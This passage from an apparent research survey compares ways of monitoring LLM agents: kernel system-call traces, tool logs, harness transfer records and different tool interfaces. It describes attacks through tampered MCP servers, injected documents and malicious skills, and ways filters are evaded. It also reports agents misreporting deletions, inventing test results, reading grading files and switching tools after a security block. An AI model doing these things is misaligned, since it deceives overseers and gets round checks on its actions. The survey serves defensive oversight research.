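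Labels can also cause a dependence explosion, because they spread further with each contact. AgentLoupe limits this by giving every independent prompt a fresh label and recording a separate link to the earlier label. The investigator gets smaller groups of events but has to follow the links between them. A label can also cover several exchanges with the model. In the scheduler test, five exchanges shared one label, so the label alone wasn't enough to identify which exchange led to the script.

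The two tests are the only evidence that AgentLoupe is effective, and its developers haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. The developers explain why AgentSight would miss both attacks, but leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work. In three timing tests, AgentLoupe slowed the agent by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%.

### Recording the effects on files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents that misused files or could have been made to do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. People are more likely to report problems than uneventful use, so the collection can't show how common such accidents are, but it does show what evidence investigators have afterwards.

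An agent's account of events is often wrong. In 68% of the reports that include the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent stated "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In another 11%, the agent gave a false account, such as invented test results. An auditor who has only the conversation could easily miss the damage.

The reports also show why a list of tool calls or commands isn't enough to reconstruct what an agent did. In 77 of them, an agent could use the shell to get around restrictions on its file tools, for example by reading a forbidden file with `cat`. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. Anthropic's sample check would likewise miss a `find` command that deletes files. Some effects don't appear in the command at all. For instance, building a program may run someone else's code that reads the user's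 passwords.

Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a filesystem that tracks the changes each command makes. The filesystem is the part of the operating system that organises files, so it handles a deletion the same way whether the agent used `rm`, Python or a custom tool. YoloFS keeps the changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. It also saves the state of the files between commands, so the agent can compare versions and undo a mistake.

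In the earlier `sed` example, the command and the system calls didn't contain Ana Ruiz's deleted entry, but comparing the saved versions would show it. The benefit comes from where the recording takes place, so the agent can keep its existing tools.

Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents matched the normal success rate of 99% and interrupted the user less often. However, undoing a file change can't recall a leaked password, and a filesystem doesn't record what an agent does to a database on another company's servers.

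### What tool-level logs leave out

Some causes of a failure don't appear in tool calls, system calls or files. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) look for these causes in the harness, the software that runs between calls to the model. The harness selects documents for the prompt, shortens long conversations, saves memories and passes work to other agents, and a log of tool calls normally contains none of these steps.

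Suppose the shop's owner tells an agent at the start of a long job never to delete a customer with an unpaid order. Hours later, the conversation becomes too long, and the harness replaces the early part with a summary that omits the rule. The agent then deletes such a customer. The tool log contains a valid call to `delete_customer`, but nothing about the lost rule. This danger is realistic because in one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

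Missing approvals keep a monitor from telling authorized actions from unauthorized ones. Shah and Kathrotia also cite an October 2026 study by Kekatos and colleagues, who ran recorded agent sessions through software that checks rules about the order of events. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without this information, a monitor can't check a rule such as "delete a customer only after a clerk has approved it", so the best it can do is flag every deletion. The software caught most of the attacks, but it also flagged 29.3% of the harmless sessions.

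It is also hard to find the step where a task went wrong from logs of this kind. On *Who&When*, a 2025 collection of failures by groups of agents, the best of the first three methods tested identified the right step in only 14.2% of cases. A later method that follows dependencies between events has done better.

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record each time it moves information. The record includes where the information came from, any approval that applies, the time, and what a summary kept or dropped. They tested this on 240 constructed runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault:

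| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| General activity log in OpenTelemetry's format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by fixed rules | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with some checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The large differences partly reflect the choice of faults. Shah and Kathrotia inserted faults that their records are designed to capture, such as a lost constraint or an approval that the agent used twice. The results show that tool logs lack the evidence for such faults, but not how often the faults occur in practice. Shah and Kathrotia's comparison between versions of their own record is more useful. Removing the information about where each piece of content came from reduced the share of correctly identified steps from 98.3% to 48.3%.

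These omissions affect both bespoke tools and shells. Neither a log entry for `delete_customer` nor one for a `sed` command includes the lost rule. A designer could make the bespoke tool require an approval number, which would be harder to enforce on a shell command, but the harness would still have to record what happened to the conversation.

Each transfer record is about 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers needs roughly half a megabyte, plus storage for any full text an auditor may want to read. Agents that work through a screen need far more storage because the auditor also needs the screenshots. A thousand screenshots can take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes.

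An auditor also has to know that nobody, including the agent, has changed the log. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness keeps the records where the agent can't modify them. Each record also contains a short code calculated from the previous record, so changing or removing an entry breaks the chain. If the agent finds a way to act that the harness doesn't log, the chain won't reveal it.

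## Agents recorded at the tool level and the kernel level at once

Researchers have tested systems such as AgentSight, which link a model's output to system calls, on only a few staged attacks each. In September 2026, King and colleagues tested detection on a much larger scale with their Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE) collection of 4,047 agent sessions. Each session has a system-call trace, a list of the available tools and a transcript. Because the three records describe the same session, the researchers could compare a detector's accuracy when it was given the kernel evidence (the system-call trace), the application evidence (the tool list and transcript) or both.

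### The sessions

Every session ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code with the same five built-in tools: `Read`, `Write`, `Bash`, `Grep` and `WebFetch`. The agent also had tools from a third-party MCP server in about half of the sessions. The median session lasted 8.8 seconds.

Each of the study's 17 threat models describes how an attack reaches the agent and what it tries to do. An attack could arrive in a tampered tool package, a file, a web page, a retrieved document, a memory file or the user's own prompt. For the tampered packages, King and colleagues altered the code of 31 real MCP servers by hand. All the credentials were fake. A local stand-in intercepted the agent's outgoing traffic, so connections to an attacker's address always succeeded, which would not be true on a real network.

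The study varies what the monitor sees and holds the agent's interface fixed, so it can't show whether an agent with fewer or more general tools would be easier to monitor. Comparing the sessions that used MCP tools with the others wouldn't show this either, because both the tools and the attacks differed.

### What the detectors received

King and colleagues reduced each session to 86 numbers, 57 from the kernel and 29 from the application:

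| Source | Features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 42 | The count, logarithm of the count and share of the total for each of 14 system calls |
| Kernel | 8 | Relations between calls, such as writes compared with reads |
| Kernel | 4 | How many different paths and network addresses appear |
| Kernel | 3 | Totals for the session |
| Application | 13 | Tool calls and results, including errors and the length of arguments |
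| Application | 10 | The length and wording of the tool list |
| Application | 4 | The length and form of the user's prompt |
| Application | 2 | Unfamiliar words and suspicious markers in tool results |

None of these numbers identifies a particular file, address or tool. The call `delete_customer(id=4471, duplicate_of=2093)` counts as one tool call with about 30 characters of arguments, and so would a harmless lookup of the same length. King and colleagues chose these features so that attackers couldn't escape detection by renaming things. But the features also leave out the names and values that make a bespoke tool call readable, so the application scores of these detectors understate how useful a tool log can be.

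Four of the ten detectors used the numbers. Two of them, XGBoost and AdaBoost, combine many small decision trees. The other two, TabPFN and TabICL, are neural networks trained in advance on other tables, and they classify a new session by comparing it with labelled sessions.

The other six were language models, which read text instead. Three Qwen3 models received 14 labelled example sessions in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the other three (two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B) on sessions from the corpus. For application evidence, all six read the tool list and the transcript, including tool names and arguments. For kernel evidence, they read a short summary with a count of each system call, the network addresses contacted and the names of temporary files.

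### Results on unfamiliar attacks

King and colleagues sorted the attacks into seven families, such as credential theft and resource exhaustion. They trained each detector on six families and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each family in turn. They also held back harmless sessions that used the same servers or tools as the test attacks, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognising the server. The Qwen3 models received examples only from the other six families.

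The table gives the average AUROC over the seven tests:

| Detector | Application | Kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
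| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

All ten detectors scored higher on kernel evidence than on application evidence, and seven scored highest on the two combined. Some of the gaps are small. XGBoost's scores of 0.703 and 0.750 differ by less than the typical standard error of each within a family, which is about 0.08. When the training data included the same kinds of attack as the test, XGBoost scored 0.922 on application evidence, 0.931 on kernel evidence and 0.988 on both, so detection was much harder with either record when the attacks were unfamiliar.

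Adding kernel evidence to application evidence improved every detector, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in all ten cases. When application evidence was added to kernel evidence, the interval showed a clear gain for only four detectors. Llama became considerably worse, which King and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the application text. The results therefore support adding kernel logs to existing tool logs more strongly than adding tool logs to existing kernel logs.

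Llama's 0.922 is the highest score in the table, but it depended heavily on the addresses and file names in the kernel summary. When the researchers replaced most of these with placeholders and trained the model again, its score fell to 0.759, about the same as XGBoost's on kernel counts. The names of temporary files, which would be different in real attacks, probably mattered more than the addresses. The staged attacks sent data to addresses from ranges reserved for documentation, which might have made them easier to detect, but only 2.7% of malicious sessions connected to such an address.

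King and colleagues also measured detection at low false-positive rates, on 1,871 sessions with third-party servers, using detectors trained on the same kinds of attack. With at most 1% of harmless sessions flagged, XGBoost, using both records, caught 86% of the attacks, while Qwen3-80B caught 0.7%. The Qwen model gave many sessions exactly the same score, so no threshold could separate them. Allowing 10% false positives raised its detection rate to 73%.

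### Counts and raw sequences

The researchers also trained four neural networks on the stream of individual system calls instead of totals. On unfamiliar families, they scored between 0.517 and 0.578. The weakest was trained only on harmless sessions, which made it the closest to Forrest's method. A fifth network took the text summary as input and scored 0.836, but the summary included addresses and file names. XGBoost's 0.750 is a fairer comparison, because XGBoost used only counts and ratios.

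King and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that the order of the calls adds nothing useful. The two networks that used order did about as well as the two that ignored it, but all four performed close to chance, so their similar results are little evidence that order doesn't matter. The researchers also didn't test weighted sequences of three calls, which had worked well on Windows malware.

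The median session started seven programs, whether harmless or malicious, but the 99th percentile was 63 for harmless sessions and 23,453 for malicious ones. Sessions that start thousands of programs are probably resource-exhaustion attacks, which hardly require a sophisticated detector. But an attack that reads one extra file would barely change the totals.

### Where different attacks leave evidence

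King and colleagues also calculated scores for 12 types of attack, averaged over the ten detectors. These come from the easier test, in which the training data included every type, so they show where the evidence lies and not how well a detector would handle something new. Five of the types illustrate the range:

| Type of attack | Application | Kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden copying of data to logs | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
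| Tampering with an audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Direct reading of credentials | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Manipulated retrieval text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In the first type, a tool's own code reads confidential data and writes it to a log. Neither step appears in the transcript, but the kernel records both.

Manipulated retrieval text, by contrast, does not show up in the system calls. If a document tells the agent to recommend a particular supplier, the agent still reads the document and writes its answer with ordinary system calls, and only the wording reveals the manipulation. The audit-log result is less certain than the others because it rests on only 11 malicious sessions.

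Checking the tool list in advance could not replace recording the session. King and colleagues ran Cisco's `mcp-scanner`, which searches tool descriptions for suspicious phrases, on the sessions with third-party servers. It flagged 15.9% of the attacks and 16.3% of the other sessions. Of the 82 tampered designs, 52 changed what a tool did without changing its description. Others used wording that the scanner's patterns didn't cover.

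Some attacks also span more than one session, as in the *AgentLoupe* test with `AGENTS.md`. ACE's detectors score each session separately, so they couldn't connect the two sessions.

### Attacks defined by their signatures

The study's most serious problem is its labels. A session counts as malicious only if the recorded evidence contains a signature written in advance. For credential theft, the signature might be a system call that opens the credentials file, followed by one that sends data to the attacker's address. The kernel features count those same calls. If more signatures rely on the kernel log than on the transcript, the labels could favour kernel detectors.

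Of the 141 attack designs, 70 had signatures that used only the kernel record, 57 used the application record at least in part, and 14 had no signature. The resulting labels were:

| Sessions | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack present and signature found | 1,358 | Malicious |
| No attack | 1,225 | Harmless |
| Attack present but the agent never used the affected tool or text | 1,002 | Harmless |
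| Attack used but signature not found | 396 | Left out |
| Attack used, of a kind with no signature in either record | 66 | Harmless |

The last row includes attacks that hide information in the timing of calls or in blank spaces. A detector would have lost points for flagging one of these attacks.

King and colleagues report two checks in the appendices. In the first, they rescored seven detectors, counting sessions without the expected signature as malicious if the agent had used the tampered tool or text. The AUROCs changed by between −0.045 and +0.010. This is fairly reassuring, since it means the detectors often gave high scores to attacks that didn't match a signature. But the detectors had still been trained on the original labels.

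The second check kept only the 239 malicious sessions in which the attack's main signature appeared in the application record. All three fine-tuned models still did better with kernel evidence on unfamiliar families, and the lead grew from 0.16–0.23 to 0.37–0.42. But some of the 239 sessions have signatures in both records, so the check doesn't isolate attacks visible only in the application record. A stronger test would take its labels from a source that no detector uses, such as a log of the fake credentials that reached the attacker's server.

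Selection is also an issue in *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that enforces rules on agents in the kernel. The system detected 77.2% of violations of 38 rules, while three methods that checked tool calls detected 34–40%. The researchers had excluded rules whose violations have no effect visible to the operating system, where a kernel monitor would do worst. Eighteen of the 38 rules depended on earlier events, as in "run tests before commit", and the tool-level methods didn't keep the necessary history. A tool-level monitor could keep that history, so this part of the gap isn't due to the level at which the monitor records.

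### Rules written for servers

Falco is an open-source program that compares system calls with written rules and raises an alarm when one matches. King and colleagues applied the default rules that could be checked with their recordings. Every session triggered at least one rule, so Falco's normal setting flagged all the harmless sessions as well as all the attacks. Scoring sessions by the number of different rules they triggered gave an AUROC of 0.565 on familiar attacks and 0.572 on unfamiliar attack families, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

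Falco's default rules flag behaviour that is unusual for a server. A web server rarely starts a shell, but Claude Code starts one to run a command. It also opens system files such as `/etc/passwd` during routine lookups and stores hidden temporary files. The rules for these three activities each matched more than 99% of both harmless and malicious sessions.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes something similar on customers' computers, using a week of Windows data from June 2026. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of blocked agent activity, measured by the number of machines affected. One common cause was a browser automation tool that decrypted saved browser data, which Sophos considered almost certainly harmless in context. OpenAI's Codex also tried to download Python from its official website with a Windows utility that attackers often misuse.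 When the security software blocked it, Codex tried another such utility. Sophos points out that switching methods like this used to help distinguish a human attacker from a simple script. Sophos doesn't report how many agents ran without triggering an alarm, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate from the data.

Better rules can make system calls much more useful. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) replaced Falco's default rules with ones for coding agents. These cover reading credentials, changing files outside the project folder, running untrusted programs or gaining extra privileges, and contacting unapproved servers. Each rule checks a single system call and its arguments, including paths and addresses that ACE's numerical features omit.

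The researchers tested the rules on skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a task. They chose five attacks and ran each task five times with a hidden instruction to run a harmful script and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. The script created a file when it ran, so the researchers could identify attacks without relying on the alarms. The rules caught 14 of the 18 attacks and raised no alarms in the other 32 runs.

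All four misses were the same attack, in which a script added an attacker's server to the project's settings in Git, a version-control program. A later upload could have sent the code to that server. The script broke no rule because it made its change inside the permitted folder and didn't contact the server. The test was also small, so even if the 32 quiet runs were independent, they would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 9%.

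In an example from Bühler and colleagues, a skill for checking citations tells the agent to run `sync_cache.sh`. The agent's log contains only that command and its exit code, 0 (success), while the system calls show a program opening the user's private key and connecting to `drop.example.net`.

Falco's rules can also work on tool calls. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* describes an experimental project that checks a coding agent's calls before they run, using named fields such as `tool.name` and `tool.file_path`. These fields make it easy to write a rule about file locations when the agent uses a file tool, but a rule about shell commands still has to search their text. One sample rule blocks any command containing `| sh`, to stop an agent from passing downloaded text to a shell. It would also block a harmless command ending in `| sha256sum`, which calculates a checksum, and an agent could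 get past it by leaving out a space, as with Anthropic's sample check. Grasso notes that Prempti, like other tool-level records, misses what a program does once it is running.

### A different agent and repeated runs

A kernel monitor also has to work across different agents. King and colleagues recorded 592 further sessions with Mistral's Devstral 2, which they ran in their own small Python program. They trained or prompted four detectors with the original Claude Code sessions and tested them on the new ones. This time the detectors were given examples of the same attack families that appeared in the test, so it measured the effect of changing the agent rather than the kind of attack.

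| Detector | Evidence | AUROC on the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | Both | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Kernel | 0.849 |
| XGBoost | Both | 0.842 |
| TabPFN | Both | 0.662 |

TabPFN failed largely because of one feature, the number of different paths beginning with `/tmp`, where programs keep temporary files. Claude Code always uses that folder, so the count was above zero in every original session, and TabPFN had no examples of a zero count. The second agent kept its results in memory, and the count was zero in 57% of its sessions. XGBoost did better because its trees could use other features.

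The near-perfect Qwen result calls for some caution because the malicious sessions came from only 13 scripted attacks and the harmless ones from seven templates. TabPFN's failure is a warning that system calls reflect how an agent's software works as well as what the agent does. An update that moved Claude Code's temporary files could have the same effect as changing the agent.

Runs vary even when the software and task are the same. Bühler and colleagues measured this by running 77 tasks three times with each of three models and comparing the commands, files and network hosts in each run. They scored similarity from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same items in the same proportions). With GPT-5.6 Terra, sets of three runs of the same task averaged 0.60, while sets that included another task averaged 0.30. Across all three models, the same-task sets were more similar in 92.2% of comparisons.

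An unusual run wasn't necessarily harmful. In one task, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. Two runs queried scholarly databases, a third also searched Bing and DuckDuckGo, and all three gave the right answer. But some successful runs deserved attention. In six of the 88 combinations of task and model where every run passed its tests, reviewers found that the agent had read the files used to grade it.

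The measure is therefore good at detecting that an agent is doing a different task, though this was easier because Bühler and colleagues always mixed in the task with the most different instructions. Misuse within the assigned task would be harder to detect, since deleting the wrong customer's record can involve the same commands and files as deleting the right one.

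## Experiments that change the agent's interface

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, changed the agent's tools, whereas the studies of kernel and tool logs changed only what the monitor received. They gave agents the same coding problems with six different interfaces and compared how the agents worked, measuring success, consistency and cost. They didn't run a monitor, so any conclusion about monitoring has to be inferred from the kind of trace each interface produced.

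### Six interfaces for the same problems

The baseline agent had only a shell. A second version added four structured tools, for searching files, viewing part of a file, replacing a piece of text and creating a file. A third added a search tool that accepted requests in ordinary English. A fourth replaced the shell with Python, and the agent wrote a block of code at each step. The last two versions let the agent record hypotheses or thoughts, which made little difference.

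Xu and colleagues tried to keep the agent's abilities the same across interfaces. Each structured tool repackages a common shell command, and the English search tool is a second agent that uses the same model and searches with `grep` and similar programs. They also inspected 100 Python blocks by hand. Ninety-seven did things a shell-only agent could also do, and the other three contained broken code whose purpose was unclear.

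Three models each made ten attempts at 65 problems from real software projects with all six interfaces, for a total of 11,700 runs. For any given model, the share of successful attempts was about the same with every interface. The difference was in how reliably an agent repeated a success. If an agent solves a problem in c of n attempts, the chance that k attempts picked at random all succeeded is

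pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With ten attempts and k = 9, a problem scores 1 if all ten succeeded, 0.1 if nine did, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the averages over all 65 problems:

| Model | Shell only | Shell and structured tools | Shell and English search | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
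| Kimi K2.5 | 0.266 | 0.280 | 0.235 | 0.249 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.252 | 0.283 | 0.295 | 0.252 |

Structured tools helped the weakest model, Qwen, far more than the other two. Its score with them was still only 0.094, about what an agent would get by solving six of the 65 problems every time. The improvement persisted when Xu and colleagues ran Qwen and Kimi 30 times on each problem.

They think structured tools helped by preventing mistakes, though they didn't test this directly. With only a shell, Qwen made 3.11 tool-use errors per run, compared with 0.35 for Kimi and 0.54 for Sonnet. Structured tools cut Qwen's malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01 per run, and edits that broke the program from 1.64 to 0.19.

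One kind of error became more common: Qwen's attempts to use a wrong target, such as a file that doesn't exist, rose from 0.52 to 0.97 per run. Xu and colleagues suggest that the structured tools check their arguments more strictly and so report mistakes that the shell doesn't. Stricter checks would also help an auditor, because a failed text replacement could leave an error in the trace, while a `sed` command that matches no lines leaves none.

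With the English search tool, the agents found more of the relevant files but also opened more irrelevant ones, and repeated attempts at the same problem had less in common. This would probably make anomaly detection harder, because harmless runs would vary more. The second agent, which runs the searches, also needs its own log. Without one, the trace contains a question and some snippets of code, but not the searches that produced the snippets.

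### Simpler records or denser ones

The interfaces also changed the number of steps in a run. Xu and colleagues give two sets of averages for the shell, so the two comparisons below are best read separately:

| Model | Operations per shell command | Steps, shell → structured tools | Steps, shell → Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 1.15 | 64 → 43 | 77 → 46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.40 | 56 → 59 | 65 → 47 |
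| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.50 | 74 → 80 | 80 → 55 |

Agents took fewer steps with Python because they put several operations into one block. Xu and colleagues' headline figure is 41.6% fewer steps, but the averages in the table give reductions of 40%, 28% and 31%. The amount of text in a run fell much less, or not at all. Qwen received about as much total output with Python as with the shell, but the average Python step returned 410 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 230 for the shell.

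With structured tools, the two stronger models took more steps because they had usually combined operations in one shell command and now had to make separate calls. Qwen rarely combined operations, and it took fewer steps with structured tools because it made fewer mistakes.

Structured tools therefore seem to give a monitor simpler records, and somewhat more of them when the model is strong, while code gives fewer, denser records. This is an inference from step counts; Xu and colleagues did not test it. Suppose the shop asks its agent to remove 30 duplicate customers. With structured tools, the trace might contain 30 text replacements, each showing the deleted line. With Python, it might contain one block that finds the duplicates and saves the remaining rows, without naming any customers. The first trace is tedious to read but easy to check line by line. To check the second, a monitor has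 to work out what the program did with that day's data.

Agents used the structured tools throughout a run but often went back to the shell near the end to run tests. A monitor for such an agent still has to interpret shell commands, though fewer of them.

### The move to shell-only agents

Some developers have been removing structured tools. *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, a blog post by Schmid (2026), describes a coding agent with only a shell and an image viewer. Schmid had recommended separate file tools a few months earlier, but now thinks models write shell commands well enough to do without them. He reports "on par or better performance" on a set of coding tasks but gives no figures. He adds that the software around the agent has to take over the protections that the tools provided, such as cutting off long outputs and blocking access to certain paths.

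Coding agents' tools have never been very specialised. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared three such agents and found that their tools were mostly for viewing files, editing files and running shell commands. MASAI, the agent with the most specialised tools, used its shell almost exclusively to run Python files, while OpenHands had fewer tools and used the shell more often. A monitor could treat an unusual shell command from MASAI as a warning sign, which is much harder to do when every action is a shell command.

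Three larger studies measured how well agents work with a shell. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 729 tasks in three business platforms, including one from ServiceNow, the researchers' employer. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from a simulated software company and from banking, consulting and law. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used programming tasks, and its agents with typed tools also had a shell.

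| Study | Tasks | Model | Typed tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bechard and colleagues | Business platforms | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.7% |
| Bechard and colleagues | Business platforms | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 77.5% |
| Mak and colleagues | Simulated company | Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 69.4% |
| Mak and colleagues | Professional analysis | Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 48.5% |
| Fan and colleagues | Software repair | Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% |
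| Fan and colleagues | Software repair | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% |
| Fan and colleagues | Software repair | Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% |

The figures from Mak and colleagues are average scores with partial credit, and the others are shares of tasks completed.

Some of the largest gaps come from missing tools. Bechard and colleagues used existing MCP servers unchanged, and 210 of their 330 ServiceNow tasks needed an action that no tool provided. Of the tasks that every kind of agent could in principle do, Sonnet completed 51.6% with typed tools and 72.7% with a shell. Even where a tool existed, it often didn't let the agent set all the necessary fields.

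Weaker models can do badly with only a shell. On a set of command-line tasks, 66% of Nemotron-3 30B's shell-only runs ended after it called tools that weren't available. But Fan and colleagues removed automatic checks on edits along with the file tools, so they can't attribute the whole difference to the interface.

A shell also gives an agent more ways to cheat. While preparing their experiment, Mak and colleagues found that agents with a shell copied answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts or read the files behind simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. The researchers blocked both shortcuts before the reported runs. They recommend a shell only where a company can isolate the code the agent runs.

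### What one shell call contains

Mak and colleagues also counted calls, which gives some idea of how dense these traces are. The call counts in this table are medians per task:

| Measure | Company tasks, typed tools | Company tasks, shell | Analysis tasks, typed tools | Analysis tasks, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 14.0 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 7.5 |
| Exact repeats of an earlier call | 16.2% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
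| Median commands per shell call | – | 4.0 | – | 1.5 |
| Median lines of code per shell call | – | 2 | – | 12 |

On the company tasks, the shell agents made nearly as many calls as the others, but a typical call contained four commands. On the analysis tasks, they wrote longer programs inside their shell commands. Mak and colleagues didn't count the operations within those programs, so the figure of 1.5 commands per call understates how much each call did.

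The drop in repeated calls could mislead a monitor. Fan and colleagues' software treats five identical calls in a row as a sign that an agent is stuck, but an agent with a shell can put the repetition inside a loop, which appears in the trace as a single call. Counting tool names wouldn't solve this, because *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) found that names alone aren't enough to tell reasonable repetition from unproductive repetition.

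Command style also depends on the model. On the analysis tasks, 83% of GPT-5.5's shell calls and 17% of Opus 4.8's used a heredoc, which includes several lines of text or code in a command. A detector trained on one model's commands might flag the other's ordinary work.

Fan and colleagues found a similar change in how agents edit files. With only a shell, the largest edit in a typical Nemotron-3 550B run grew from 18 lines to 54, and the model returned less often to files it had already changed. On the command-line tasks, the share of its file-writing actions that created or replaced a whole file rose from 51% to 76%. As with the shop's customer file, an auditor would need earlier copies to see what had changed. Mistral's largest edits, however, shrank from 87 lines to 68.

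Two of Schmid's examples show that some dense records are much more readable than others. In one, a single call renames a variable in four files and then runs six more commands to format and test the code. A programmer can check it fairly easily because the script lists each piece of old text beside its replacement. In the other, a script loads compressed server logs into a temporary database, calculates which pages fail most often, returns at most five rows and deletes the database. The trace contains the program and its answer but none of the data the program read, so a monitor couldn't tell from it whether the answer was right.

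### One general operation with separate fields

A general interface doesn't have to be a shell. To find out why their shell agents did so well, Bechard and colleagues built another agent with a single tool:

```
api_call(method, path, body, query)
```

The tool sends a request to the platform and returns the reply. The agent had no shell and no files, but with Sonnet it completed 73.5% of the tasks at about a quarter of the shell agent's cost. The shell agent completed 72.7%. With Opus 4.6, the single-tool agent completed 79.2% and the shell agent 78.7%. Most of the shell's advantage over the typed tools therefore came from unrestricted access to the platform, which the single tool also provided.

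This is probably the most useful result here for anyone who wants both a general interface and a readable trace. The tool applies a few methods to resources with addresses, much like Fielding's design for the web. A monitor can find the action in `method` and its target in `path` without interpreting any code. The body can still contain almost anything, and some platforms let a request run code. But an agent that changes 50 records one at a time has to make 50 calls, each with its own entry in the trace, where a shell agent could write one loop. Bechard and colleagues consider this a drawback because it would make large jobs slower and more expensive.

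They also audited every request that could change data, in about 2,900 runs each of the shell agent and the agent with typed tools:

| Measure | Shell | Typed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one write request | 73.0% | 47.4% |
| Write requests per task | 3.30 | 1.23 |
| Write requests that the platform refused | 31% | 2% |
| Information-only tasks with a write request | 9 of 465 | 2 of 466 |

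Most of the shell agent's extra requests were retries, so a monitor that treated refused requests as suspicious would raise many false alarms about that agent. The unrequested changes were rare with both interfaces, but they matter more. In one task that only required reading a security token, three of the four models tried to replace the token.

Bechard and colleagues left their web agent out of the audit because a click that submits a form looks the same in the trace as one that opens a menu. They could audit the shell agent because its commands were uniform. In the ServiceNow runs they examined most closely, 97.3% of its calls used `curl`, a program that sends web requests. They accept that typed tools still have an advantage in "auditability that does not depend on interpreting shell commands", but only when those tools can do the task. On 12 tasks, the agent with typed tools lacked the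 tool it needed, so it used another to create and run a script on the server, which is harder to audit than the request the script replaced.

Bechard and colleagues suggest, but haven't built, a proxy that would log a shell agent's requests in a readable form. The proxy is a program that would relay the agent's requests and hold the password that the platform requires. The agent couldn't reach the platform any other way, so the proxy could record every request, whatever the command looked like.

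Mak and colleagues tested a different compromise, programmatic tool calling. The agent writes a program that can act only by calling typed tools. A typical program used two of these tools. The software that runs the program could log each call separately, even inside a loop, so a monitor would get typed records of what the program did. However, agents scored lower with this interface than with a shell. On the company tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 52.9% with programmatic tool calling and 69.4% with a shell.

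### No direct test of monitors

No published experiment appears to have compared a monitor's accuracy on the same agent and tasks with different tool interfaces.

Small details of an agent's software could affect such a test. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 33,583 traces from 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The agent reported a result without running any tool in up to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model. This happened mainly because the software let a model write a tool call and a final answer together, then ended the run without making the call. Gurram also tested a simple rule-based monitor that withheld suspicious answers, but it did no better than withholding answers at random. All the agents used typed tools, so the study doesn't show whether a shell would have been better or worse.

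A direct test would give one model the same harmless and harmful tasks with a shell, with structured tools and with something like `api_call`, and run the same monitor on all the traces. Researchers would have to count false alarms per task, because the number of calls differs between interfaces. They would also have to identify harmful runs by their effects on files and databases, so that the definition of an attack doesn't favor any interface. They would need to report any attacks that are possible only with a shell separately, to avoid confusing an interface that prevents an attack with one that makes it easier to detect.

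Part of this would be easy to do, because Xu and colleagues have released their code and data. Since their agents were doing ordinary programming work, running a monitor on those traces would show how often it raises false alarms with each interface, but not how many attacks it would catch.

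## Experiments with monitors that read agents' actions

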